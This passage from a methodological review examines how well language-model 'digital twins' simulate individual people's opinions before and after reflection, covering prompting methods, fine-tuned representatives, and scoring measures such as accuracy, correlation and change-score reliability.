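He and colleagues also tested whether the model was learning about the individual. Replacing one evaluator's examples with another's lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so some of the benefit came from information specific to that evaluator. When an evaluator disagreed with the majority, the method predicted their judgment correctly about 36 percent of the time. Always predicting the majority view would get all of those items wrong, but picking one of the three options at random would get a third of them right.

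The method also showed no statistically significant improvement over a rule that always predicts the evaluator's own most frequent choice. If the woman gives nearly all advice a four, a developer should check that the simulation predicts her ratings better than always guessing four.

He and colleagues left retrieval and fine-tuning for later work. Kinzinger and Hartmann also suggest choosing survey questions for their relevance to the question being predicted, but they did not test this. Retrieval seems sensible when a record is too long for the prompt, but it could also hide a useful inconsistency. A search for "bank charges" might find the woman's complaint about the phone contract and miss her remark that she never reads terms because life is too short.

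Before building the simulation, a developer can also ask the person to reflect, so that the model has a record of the person's own conclusions and has to infer less. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led 30 participants through conversations in which they criticised the behaviour of AI agents and worked out what they preferred. A second model then used each conversation to judge new behaviour on that participant's behalf, and was 9 to 12 percent more accurate than a version without the reflection.

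### Ways of adding the reflection

The simplest way to simulate more thought is to add a sentence to the prompt: "She has now considered this for an hour." This adds no new facts, so it relies on the model having learned from its training text how an hour's thought would affect the simulated person. Stories about careful thinkers may mostly describe people who found their mistake, but the 2017 pilot on fast and slow judgments showed that real people often don't.

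The prompt can include the briefing material that the person would read. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) does this for America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered voters. The study asks five models to answer on a 0-to-10 scale before and after a briefing.

This method can get both answers wrong. A model processes the whole document, including a penalty in clause 14, while a real customer may stop reading at clause 3. The model may also have learned from its training text that fixed deposits usually carry penalties. Its simulated "before" answer may then already include the fact that the briefing is supposed to reveal, and the simulated change will be too small. The developer therefore has to simulate what the customer doesn't know, as well as what she learns.

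Another method has the model reason in her voice before it answers. It might write, "I hadn't realised I'd lose six months' interest, though I don't expect to need the money." This assumes that the model writes down the considerations that would occur to her, and that they affect the rating. The German study found that reasoning could improve the correlation between twins and people, but the models were answering ordinary survey questions. The improvement may come from better use of a person's record, so it doesn't show that the model can accurately imitate a person's second thoughts.

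Simulating a discussion requires several personas, who exchange messages before each gives a new answer. The developer also has to simulate the other participants accurately, along with who speaks, who listens and who gives way. An early mistake can affect every later message. The developer can test whether the exchange made any difference by comparing it with a sealed monologue, in which the persona speaks for several rounds without seeing the others' messages.

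*Before You Poll with LLMs* includes a shortcut that inserts other participants' responses between the briefing and the question, which the paper calls only a partial approximation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had small groups of real people discuss political questions through an AI mediator. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In separate groups, people only read and rated each other's opinions, and agreement did not change. Showing a persona a list of opinions may therefore simulate a different experience from a discussion.

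The prompt can also reveal an outcome, as in *RLHS*, such as a broken boiler that forces the woman to withdraw her savings early. Instead of picking a single outcome, the developer could average over several:

expected rating = Σ p(o) · r(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o and r(o) is the rating the woman would give after it. If there is a 10 percent chance of an early withdrawal and a rating of one, and a 90 percent chance of an uneventful five years and a rating of five, the expected rating is 4.6. That may be a useful figure for judging the advice, but it isn't a forecast of what she will say, since in either case she would say one or five.

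Finally, a developer can fine-tune a model on real pairs of baseline and follow-up answers. This method makes the fewest assumptions about how people reflect, but it needs the most data.

### Showing or withholding the baseline answer

The following prompt combines a short persona with briefing material and leaves out the baseline answer:

> Answer as a 46-year-old nurse who likes to keep some savings within reach. She once gave a phone contract two out of five because nobody had told her about the exit fee. An AI assistant recommended a five-year fixed deposit to her, and its reply is below. She has since spent ten minutes reading the full terms, which are also below. How would she rate the assistant's advice now, from 1 to 5? Give only the number.

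The other version adds one sentence before the question:

> Before she read the terms, she rated the advice 5 out of 5.

Suppose her real follow-up answer is two, down from five, for a change score of −3. Without the extra sentence, the model also predicts two. But when the developer removes the terms and asks for her original rating, the model predicts three. It therefore gets the reflected answer right but simulates a change of only −1. A developer who checked only the final rating would have missed that the model was wrong about both the starting point and the effect of the terms.

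The extra sentence gives the model her starting point, so it only has to predict how far she will move from five. But the model can now score well by copying. If 70 percent of customers keep their original rating, a model that repeats every baseline answer will be exactly right for 70 percent of them without predicting any effect of reflection.

Published studies have used both versions. *Before You Poll with LLMs* asks the "before" and "after" questions separately and never shows the model its earlier answer. The paper's reason is that participants in America in One Room did not see their earlier answers either. But those participants still had the opinions behind their answers, while a model that starts afresh has only its persona to draw on.

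In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), simulated participants receive their previous ratings and a transcript of the discussion, and the prompt tells them to "update your ratings". That wording suggests that the ratings should change. Asking "What is your rating now?" would leave a participant free to keep the same rating.

To forecast what a particular customer will say, it makes sense to show the model her real baseline answer, which is probably the most informative fact available. The forecast then has to be more accurate than a prediction that her answer won't change. To find out whether the model has learned how the terms affect people, the developer should withhold the baseline answer and compare the simulated change with the real one. In either case, the developer should also run the prompt without the terms, or with an irrelevant document in their place. If the simulated answer still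 drops from five to three, the terms can't be the cause.

### Whether extra reasoning changes a model's opinions

In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested how producing more text before answering affects a model's stated opinions. They asked ten models questions on 20 topics, including immigration, surrogacy and free speech. The models answered directly in one condition, reasoned first in another, and in a third received their own reasoning and answer back with an instruction to reconsider.

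Each model answered every question five times. Kour and colleagues scored answers from −1 to 1, with neutral at 0, and calculated reliability for one question as

reliability = 1 − average of |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the scores of two repeated answers, and the average covers every pair. A reliability of 1 means that all the answers were the same. Refusals counted as a separate kind of answer.

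Asking models to reconsider made nine of the ten less reliable than asking them to answer directly, and left one unchanged. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, fell the most, from 0.92 to 0.82. So a developer who runs a "reconsider" prompt once may mistake random variation for a change of mind. Running the prompt several times with the instruction to reconsider, and several times without it, would help to distinguish the two.

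Reasoning strengthened opinions in six of the ten models and weakened them in four. On a scale of 0 to 1, where 0 is completely neutral, the strength of GPT-4o's opinions rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when it reasoned, while LLaMA 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. When the models then reconsidered their reasoned answers, their opinions usually weakened slightly.

Large reversals were rare. Kour and colleagues counted how often the reconsidered answer differed from the reasoned one by more than one point on the two-point scale, and the rate ranged from almost zero for GPT-4o to 8 percent for LLaMA 3.2 3B.

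On reconsideration, some models changed an answer because they produced an argument that they should reply as an AI and not as a human. In a simulation of the woman, that would be a serious error, because the model would give a cautious assistant's view instead of her second thoughts. A developer who saw only the final number could easily mistake it for her more considered answer.

The study isn't direct evidence about people. The models gave their own answers without a persona and received no new evidence, and Kour and colleagues note that they had no human baseline. GPT-4o rarely reversed its opinion, but that doesn't mean people rarely do. The models are also more than a year old, and current ones may react differently. The results do show that an instruction to think again can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to how people think.

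### Models trained on people's reactions

Prompting depends on what a general-purpose model has already learned about people. Researchers at Google DeepMind have trained models on records of how particular individuals reacted to a text.

Tessler and colleagues' mediator, the Habermas Machine, contains one such predictor. Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, using a rule that stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

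Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. This result measures the whole system, so it is only indirect evidence that the reward model can predict one person's reaction. Participants might prefer a statement because it is well written, and a wrong prediction for one member may not matter if the predictions for the other four are right.

The reward model predicts participants' preferences among statements rather than changes in their views, although participants did rate their own positions before and after the discussion. In end-of-round surveys, they reported no change in their view 60 percent of the time and a move towards the group 30 percent. Those who endorsed the final statement more strongly were more influenced by the other members' initial positions, so predicting endorsement might help predict who will move.

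In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used data from the same project to simulate the criticism. Their models received the question, a participant's opinion, the draft statement and, optionally, further information about the participant, then wrote the criticism that person might have written. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. The dataset covered 2,290 participants in 1,662 discussions, and no participant or question appeared in both the training and validation sets.

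Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative need not reproduce a person's exact words. The participants should end up equally satisfied with the final statement whether the real person or the simulation supplied the criticism. They define the gap as

gap = max L(E[Q(ω) | real people], E[Q(ω) | simulated people])

where ω is the final statement, Q gives each participant's satisfaction with it, E is the average over possible outcomes, and L measures the difference. The maximum covers all the ways of running the discussion and measuring satisfaction that the researchers want to allow for. In the experiment there was one mediator, and a model estimated the satisfaction.

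Estimated satisfaction fell significantly when untuned models supplied the criticisms, but little or not at all when fine-tuned models did. Fine-tuning also made the models assign a higher probability to the words people had actually written.

In one published example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The small fine-tuned model wrote that it agreed and that the statement captured the issue well. The large one repeated the participant's fear. The participant's real criticism also raised this fear, but prefaced it with "as I said earlier", so the large model may mainly have repeated a point from the written opinion in its prompt. That is a reasonable way to predict a criticism, but it would not work for a thought the person had only after reading the draft.

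The definition of a good representative also misses some errors. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so replacing one person's comments often made little difference, whatever the simulation wrote. A model might therefore pass the test even if it simulated a lone dissenter as agreeing with the group. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that only people's own endorsement can properly settle whether a simulation represents them, but they did not ask the participants for it.

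### Training on before-and-after answers

*Capturing Opinion Shifts in Deliberative Discourse through Frequency-based Quantum deep learning methods* (2025) describes an algorithm meant to learn directly from before-and-after answers. More than 100 university participants answered questions about skincare safety, ketchup ingredients or storing data in DNA, saw a balanced presentation, and answered again. The algorithm's task was to predict each person's later answers from their earlier ones and the content of the presentation.

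That is close to the right task, but the dataset is small, and the researchers enlarged it with answers written by language models. Psychology faculty checked that these answers were plausible and fitted theories of deliberation, but people sometimes change their minds in ways that seem implausible and don't fit the theories. If the validation set also includes generated answers, a good score may partly reflect skill at predicting a language model.

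Organisers of deliberative events have collected much larger sets of real answers. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three events in which participants answered on a 0-to-10 scale before receiving any briefing materials and again after the last session. For one event, Shaping Our Future, the researchers could link each small group's transcript to its members' answers, so a model could be trained on what participants actually said. The transcripts might help a model learn which conversations come before a shift in opinion. But this event, unlike the other two, had no control group, so a model could not learn from it how much of the shift would have happened anyway.

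An answer from the middle of the process would also help. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured people's opinions at the start, after they had reflected alone, and after a group discussion. An AI-guided exercise led to more reconsideration during the solitary stage than either a static exercise or the control condition. But by the end, the average total shift was almost the same size in all three groups (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79). A model trained only on the first and last answers could not learn that the exercises had worked differently.

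The number of people can also overstate the amount of training data. The 200 bank customers who read the terms would provide 200 pairs of answers, but all about one document. From the ratings alone, a model could learn to subtract 1.5 points from everybody, including the 0.3 points that the control group lost without reading anything. It would predict the average for the next 200 readers quite well, but it would have no basis for predicting how people would respond to a different bank's terms.

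## Scoring a simulation against what people later said

A model that subtracts 1.5 points from everybody's rating doesn't distinguish readers who are furious about the penalty from readers who don't mind it. Whether it still counts as a good simulation depends on the scoring method, and the most common method would overrate it.

### Accuracy

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, compared digital twins with the people they imitate in 19 studies. For each question, they calculated

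accuracy = 1 − [(1/n) Σ |ŷₚ − yₚ|] / (max − min)

where yₚ is person p's real answer, ŷₚ is the simulated answer, n is the number of people, and max and min are the ends of the scale. On a 0-to-10 scale, an average miss of one point gives an accuracy of 0.9.

A guess near the middle of the scale can score well because it can't miss by much. If real answers spread evenly from 0 to 10, always guessing 5 misses by 2.5 points on average and scores 0.75, while random guesses score about 0.67. Real opinions often bunch together, which makes guessing even easier. If everybody answers between 6 and 8, always guessing 7 scores at least 0.9. Peng and colleagues' twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers to the same questions.

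Guessing the same answer for everyone can do especially well if that answer is the item mean, the average human answer to the question. The error for each person is that person's distance from the average, so the guess is accurate wherever people mostly agree. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found six papers that used simulated people and compared the predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, and none reported how well the item mean would have done.

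### Correlation and spread

To find out whether a simulation can tell people apart, researchers can take one question and calculate the correlation across people:

r = Σ (yₚ − ȳ)(ŷₚ − m) / √[Σ (yₚ − ȳ)² · Σ (ŷₚ − m)²]

where ȳ is the average real answer and m is the average simulated one. The result is 1 if simulated answers rise exactly in line with real ones, around 0 if there is no relationship, and negative if people with high answers tend to get low simulated ones. A prediction that is the same for everybody has no correlation at all, because the formula then divides by zero.

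When Peng and colleagues gave the twins full personas instead of demographics alone, the correlation on one question about lack of control rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. But correlation ignores the level of the answers, so a model that puts everyone three points too high can still have a correlation of 1.

The correlation must be calculated across people for each question, not across questions for each person. Nearly everyone gives high answers to some questions, so a list of each question's average answer will resemble almost anyone's answers. When Ahn and colleagues calculated correlations across questions for each person, other participants' average answers scored higher than the twins (0.415 compared with 0.350).

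A third measure compares how widely the answers vary:

spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated answers / standard deviation of real answers

A ratio below 1 indicates under-dispersion, meaning that the simulated answers vary less than the real ones. On one survey question in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 30 people's answers averaged 2.07, with a standard deviation of 0.83. One model's answers averaged 1.99, but the standard deviation between its simulated people was only 0.07, a ratio of about 0.08. The model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts.

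Some narrowing is reasonable in a forecast. If the correlation with real answers is 0.5, the predictions with the smallest squared error spread only half as widely as the answers, because a forecaster who is unsure about somebody should stay near the average. But a pollster using the same predictions would badly underestimate how many people hold extreme views. Adding random noise would bring the ratio of the two spreads up to 1, but it would make the individual predictions worse.

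A model can avoid this conflict by giving a probability for each possible answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) scores such forecasts with measures that include the Brier score, Σ (pₖ − oₖ)², where lower is better. Here pₖ is the probability given to answer k, and oₖ is 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the rest. The earlier forecast for the woman with the deposit gave a 90 percent chance that she says five and a 10 percent chance that she says one. It scores 0.02 if she says five and 1.62 if she says one. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probabilities they believe.

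### Removing the item mean

To score many questions together, Ahn and colleagues first convert every answer to a 0-to-100 scale. They then subtract each question's average human answer from both the real and the simulated answers:

d = real answer − human item mean

d̂ = simulated answer − human item mean

de-meaned R² = [correlation of d and d̂]²

The correlation covers every person-question pair. Suppose customers rate the assistant's advice 80 for clarity and 40 for completeness on average. A customer who gives 70 and 60 has deviations of −10 and +20 from those averages. A model that predicts 80 and 40 for everybody has deviations of zero, so it gets no credit for predicting that customers would rate the advice higher for clarity than for completeness.

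For a single question, de-meaned R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual answers across people. Squaring removes the sign, so a model whose predictions had a perfect negative correlation with people's answers would score 1. Researchers should look at the unsquared correlation first.

### Scoring the change

Researchers can apply all of these measures to the follow-up answers. To test whether the simulation predicted the effect of reflection, they also need each person's change score, which is the follow-up answer minus the baseline answer. They can then check three things.

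- Direction: does the average simulated answer move the same way as the average real one?
- Size: what is the average simulated change divided by the average real change? A ratio of 1 is right, and a negative ratio means the model moved people the wrong way.
- Individual differences: do the people whose answers changed most have the largest simulated changes? The correlation of simulated and real change scores measures this.

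*Before You Poll with LLMs* classifies simulated shifts by direction and size as match, overshoot, reversal or rigidity. It reports shifts for groups, not the correlation of individual change scores, and group averages can hide large individual changes. In its human data, participants' answers to five questions about political opponents moved by an average of only −0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale, because rises and falls mostly cancelled out. The average movement was 2.09 points when direction was ignored.

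A small average change also makes the size ratio unstable. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average change of −0.21 runs from −0.33 to −0.09, so a simulated change of −1 could be anywhere from three to eleven times too large.

The questions must also be scored in the same direction before they are averaged. A higher answer means more hostility on four of the five questions but less on the fifth, which asks whether opponents have good reasons for their views. Participants' answers to the fifth question rose by 1.01, which the paper's average counts as an increase in hostility. Reversing that question's scores changes the average from −0.21 to about −0.62. A simulated change of −1 on the corrected scale would then be 1.6 times the real change, but it would seem nearly five times as large if compared with the uncorrected average.

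If the study has a control group, researchers should calculate the correlation of change scores separately within each group. Suppose a model predicts a fall of 1.5 for every customer who read the terms and 0.3 for every customer who didn't. Across all 400 customers its predictions will correlate with the real changes, though it can't distinguish any two readers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, handle this by subtracting each group's average first:

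r within groups = correlation of (Y − average Y in the group) and (Ŷ − average Ŷ in the group)

where Y is the real outcome and Ŷ the simulated one.

They applied this to twelve behavioural tasks. One tested framing, in which people respond differently to the same choice when it is worded differently. The average effect was 0.761 standard deviations for people and 0.941 for their twins, but the correlation within groups was only 0.003. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each group would not have changed the average effect. Another task had the highest correlation of the twelve, 0.260, even though the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction. Researchers therefore can't infer the correlation from the average effect, or the average effect from the correlation.

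### Five people on a 0-to-10 scale

Suppose five people answer 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 before reading a briefing, and 4, 4, 6, 6 and 8 afterwards. Their change scores are +2, 0, +1, −1 and 0, which average +0.4. The table compares five forecasts.

| Forecast | Predicted changes | Accuracy | Correlation with follow-up answers | Simulated / real mean change | Correlation of change scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
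| No change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | undefined |
| Two points up | +2, +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 5 | undefined |
| Shuffled changes | 0, +2, −1, 0, +1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 | −0.35 |
| Near miss | +1, 0, +1, −1, 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Follow-up item mean | +3.6, +1.6, +0.6, −1.4, −2.4 | 0.87 | undefined | 1 | 0.77 |

Predicting no change scores 0.92 because the average person moved by only 0.8 points. Any model that has seen the baseline answers should have to beat that score. Adding two points to every baseline answer overshoots the average change fivefold, but the correlation with the follow-up answers stays at 0.90 because adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

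The shuffled forecast contains the right changes but pairs them with the wrong people. The average and spread of its changes match the real ones exactly, but the correlation between predicted and real changes is −0.35. Its predicted follow-up answers still correlate at 0.73 with the real ones because each prediction starts from the person's own baseline answer. A researcher who looked only at the follow-up answers could easily think the model had predicted how the briefing affected individuals.

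The near miss has one error, predicting that the first person would move by one point instead of two. This error halves the average predicted change, but the correlation of change scores is still 0.94. Researchers should therefore report both the size ratio and the correlation.

The result in the last row is surprising because all five people get the same prediction, 5.6, which is the average follow-up answer. But subtracting their baseline answers turns this constant into a large predicted rise for people who started low and a large predicted fall for people who started high. Real answers often move the same way, partly because an unusually low answer may have been low by chance. *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained From Nested Data* lists this negative link between starting scores and change scores among the reasons researchers avoid change scores.

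A correlation of 0.77 between predicted and real changes may therefore show only that the model pulled everyone towards the average. A fairer test is to compare the model with a straight line fitted to other participants' answers:

predicted follow-up answer = a + b × baseline answer

If b is below 1, the line moves extreme answers towards the middle without using anything else about the person. The simulation has to predict people's later answers more accurately than this line does to show that the rest of the persona, or the model's reading of the briefing, is helping.

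### Comparisons that use less information

The item mean should be calculated from the follow-up answers, since the average baseline answer would miss any general shift, and it should exclude the person whose answer is being predicted. Ahn and colleagues divide participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the averages of the other four. In the small example, leaving each person out lowers the item mean's accuracy from 0.87 to 0.84.

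The follow-up item mean is a much fairer baseline when a developer claims to know what a particular woman would say than when the aim is to estimate an average. If the average of other people's answers predicts hers better than the simulation does, the developer has little reason to call the simulation hers. However, nobody has the item mean in advance, and the point of the simulation was to avoid collecting those answers. According to Ahn and colleagues, another team excluded similar baselines for this reason. That objection is reasonable when the aim is to estimate an average, because a model that gets close to the item mean without seeing any follow-up answers is useful.

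A demographic table is a harder baseline to beat. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use one that looks up the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics, and they also train standard statistical models on demographics. Comparing a twin with these baselines can show whether it is only imitating a type of person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built simulated respondents from participants in a European survey. Two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for each profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the matched individuals' answers.

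Swapping personas tests whether a prediction depends on the individual. In the simplest version, researchers randomly reassign the finished predictions to other participants and recalculate the scores. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the best of the predictions from Peng and colleagues' studies. De-meaned R² fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent, so the original predictions contained information about particular people, although not much.

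Accuracy changes less when predicted answers are swapped. Averaged over every possible ordering of the near-miss forecast's five predicted answers, accuracy is 0.82, which still sounds respectable.

If the model has seen each person's baseline answer, shuffling the finished predictions between people doesn't show whether their interview or survey histories helped. Scores may fall only because each person now has a prediction based on someone else's baseline answer. A better test is to run the model again with each person's own baseline answer and another person's history. If the predictions are just as good, using the person's own history didn't help.

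### People's own consistency as a ceiling

People often answer the same question differently the next time, even without new information. Classical test theory, a standard account of measurement, treats an answer as a stable part plus random error. Test-retest consistency, which is how closely people's later answers match their earlier ones, shows how large the stable part is.

Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions from Twin-2K-500, which participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. After subtracting each question's mean answer, they found a correlation of 0.612 between the two sets of answers. Under their model, 61.2 percent of the variation between people's answers is stable and the rest is noise. If the noise is unpredictable, no simulation can achieve an R² above 0.612 on these adjusted answers, or a correlation above about 0.78.

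The person's own earlier answer falls short of this ceiling because it also contains noise. It correlates with the later answer at 0.612, which gives an R² of about 0.37. In principle, a simulation could therefore predict a person's next answer better than their previous answer does.

Some studies divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. A method that ignores differences between people can still score well on this measure. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of one such test, predicting each question's mean answer for everyone reached 92.6 percent of human retest accuracy, which was higher than the twins' score.

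The control group is the best source of retest data for a study of reflection. A short interval between the two answers can make people look more consistent than they are, because some will remember their first answer and repeat it.

### Why change is noisier than the answers

Subtracting one answer from another removes much of what they share, which is mostly the person's stable opinion, and combines the noise in both. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tests, says that differences between highly correlated measures tend to be unreliable mainly because subtraction removes variation between people.

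Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that isn't random error. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the formula for a change score:

reliability of change = (R₁ + R₂ − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the baseline and follow-up answers, and r is the correlation between them. This version assumes that the two sets of answers have equal variances. If R is the average reliability, it simplifies to

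reliability of change = (R − r) / (1 − r)

Suppose both sets of answers have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and correlate with each other at 0.6. Each set has an error variance of 0.2, so the change scores have an error variance of 0.4. Their total variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. Half of that is error, so the reliability of the change scores is 0.5. Perfect forecasts of how much each person's true opinion changed would correlate with the measured changes at √0.5, or about 0.71.

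The limit is much lower when answers are less reliable. If the reliability is 0.612, as in the Twin-2K-500 data, and the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.5, the reliability of change is 0.22. A perfect forecast of true change would then correlate at only about 0.47 with measured change, so a model that scored 0.3 on the same data would reach nearly two-thirds of the maximum.

This limit assumes that the forecast contains only true change. A model that has seen the baseline answers can also use the noise in them, because a baseline answer that was too low by chance makes the measured change too large. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, a forecaster who knew everyone's true opinion at follow-up and subtracted their measured baseline answers could reach 0.87. Predicting that everyone's follow-up answer will equal the item mean, then subtracting their baseline answers,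 would reach 0.45. Researchers should compare a model with these two forecasts before treating a correlation of 0.45 as evidence that it can predict how individuals change their minds.

The paper on growth modeling accepts that change scores can work well when the original answers are reliable and people truly change by very different amounts. But *Beyond classical metrics* points out that if everybody changes by the same amount, even a perfect measure can have a reliability that is near zero or undefined. If the terms of the deposit lowered every customer's true rating by 1.2 points, there would be no individual differences in change for a model to predict, so a low correlation wouldn't count against the model.

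Researchers can reduce the noise by asking more questions about the same opinion. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, averaging two equally good questions halves the error variance and raises the reliability of change from 0.5 to 0.67. The limit for a perfect forecast of true change then rises from 0.71 to 0.82. Averaging over people reduces the noise in the mean change even more. With 200 people, the standard error of the mean change in this example is only about 0.06 of a standard deviation of the original answers, so a study can measure the average effect of a briefing quite precisely even if it measures each person's change poorly.

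## How well digital twins predict a person's answers without new information

If a model is given a customer's interview and survey history and still can't predict how she would rate the advice today, we have little reason to trust its prediction of how she would rate it after reading the terms. A developer could include her current rating in the prompt, but the model would still have to infer from the rest of her record how much a hidden penalty matters to her, which takes much the same skill as predicting her other answers.

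Predicting a person's present answers is also easier than predicting their answers after reflection, because nothing happens to the person between the record and the question. Success is only weak evidence that a digital twin can simulate reflection, but failure is a reason to doubt that it can.

### Twins built from interviews and surveys

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging results. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

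In the original version of the paper, twins built from the interviews reproduced people's GSS answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The researchers have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic, and added twins built from survey answers. The twins never received the answer they had to predict. The table shows how often each method matched the participant's answer on 150 GSS questions.

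| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On the measure that gave 85 percent in the original version, the interview twins now score 87 percent and the combined twins 92 percent. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because always guessing the most common answer would score 75 percent. The interview twins close half the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, and the combined twins close about two-thirds. Twins that have only demographics barely improve on the guess.

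Part of the gain comes from finding facts in the interviews. The researchers removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. This is a good way to predict a person's present answers, but it would not show how a customer will react to a penalty she has never heard of.

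When the researchers randomly deleted 80 percent of each interview transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

For personality traits, the correlation between simulated and real scores rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.86 with the combined record, compared with 0.95 for people's own retest. In the economic games, the combined record did not improve predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined twins' predictions differed from people's choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for the demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everybody. People's retest choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may record the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake.

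The five experiments come closest to a test of reflection, because some participants read or experienced something that others did not. The combined twins ranked the effects well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes, but five studies are very few for a correlation. The typical simulated effect was 4.9 times too large. These effect sizes are the difference between two groups divided by the spread of answers, so if the twins' answers are too alike, the simulated effect will be too large even when the raw difference is right.

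Outsiders can't fully check these results because the researchers have not released the interviews, which contain a lot of personal information. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the paper afterwards.

### A public dataset with a repeat wave

Twin-2K-500 is much easier to check. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Database Report* that 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions in four waves in early 2025, each spending about 2.4 hours in total. The fourth wave repeated 88 earlier questions from classic experiments on judgment and a survey about buying products at various prices. The researchers built each twin from the person's other answers and had it predict the answers to those 88.

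The twins were 71.7 percent accurate on average, compared with 81.7 percent for the participants' own retest. Toubia and colleagues therefore report that the twins reached 88 percent of the retest benchmark, which they regard as a lower bound on what better twins could do. But random answers were 59.2 percent accurate, or 72 percent of the benchmark.

The twins reproduced only about half of the effects that the experiments found in people, and some of the failures are important for simulated reflection. One experiment was meant to show that an arbitrary high or low number influences people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. About 10 percent of the participants gave the correct answer, 54, compared with 98.8 percent of their twins, so the arbitrary number had no effect on the twins.

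Another question offered a vaccine with a 5 percent risk of death against a flu with a 10 percent risk. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, but only 4 percent of twins did. A briefing that explained the risks clearly might change many people's minds, but it would seem useless when tested on twins, because nearly all of them had already accepted the vaccine.

### Nineteen new studies

Language models have probably learned about many classic experiments from their training text, so reproducing a famous result is weak evidence that a twin can predict a person. Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) therefore invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, the *Science Advances* version of their mega-study, reports the results. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring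 algorithms and willingness to share a news article, and some used previously unpublished material.

Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with the person's full survey record, about 128,000 characters. The researchers compared these twins with versions given less information.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
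| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily have been chance. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's actual answers rose more clearly, so the personal answers helped the model tell people apart. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people on a typical question.

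The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer typically differed from the human average by about a third of the standard deviation of the human answers. The researchers calculated that asking around ten real people would give a similarly accurate estimate of the average.

Peng and colleagues name five distortions, which they identified in exploratory analyses after seeing the data. They had preregistered the studies and the use of correlation.

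- *Insufficient individuation*: the twins stay too close to what the model would answer with no information about the person.
- *Stereotyping*: they rely heavily on demographics, even when the record contains much more.
- *Representation bias*: they are more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.
- *Ideological biases*: they tend to be more trusting of other people and more relaxed about technology than their human counterparts. For example, they were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
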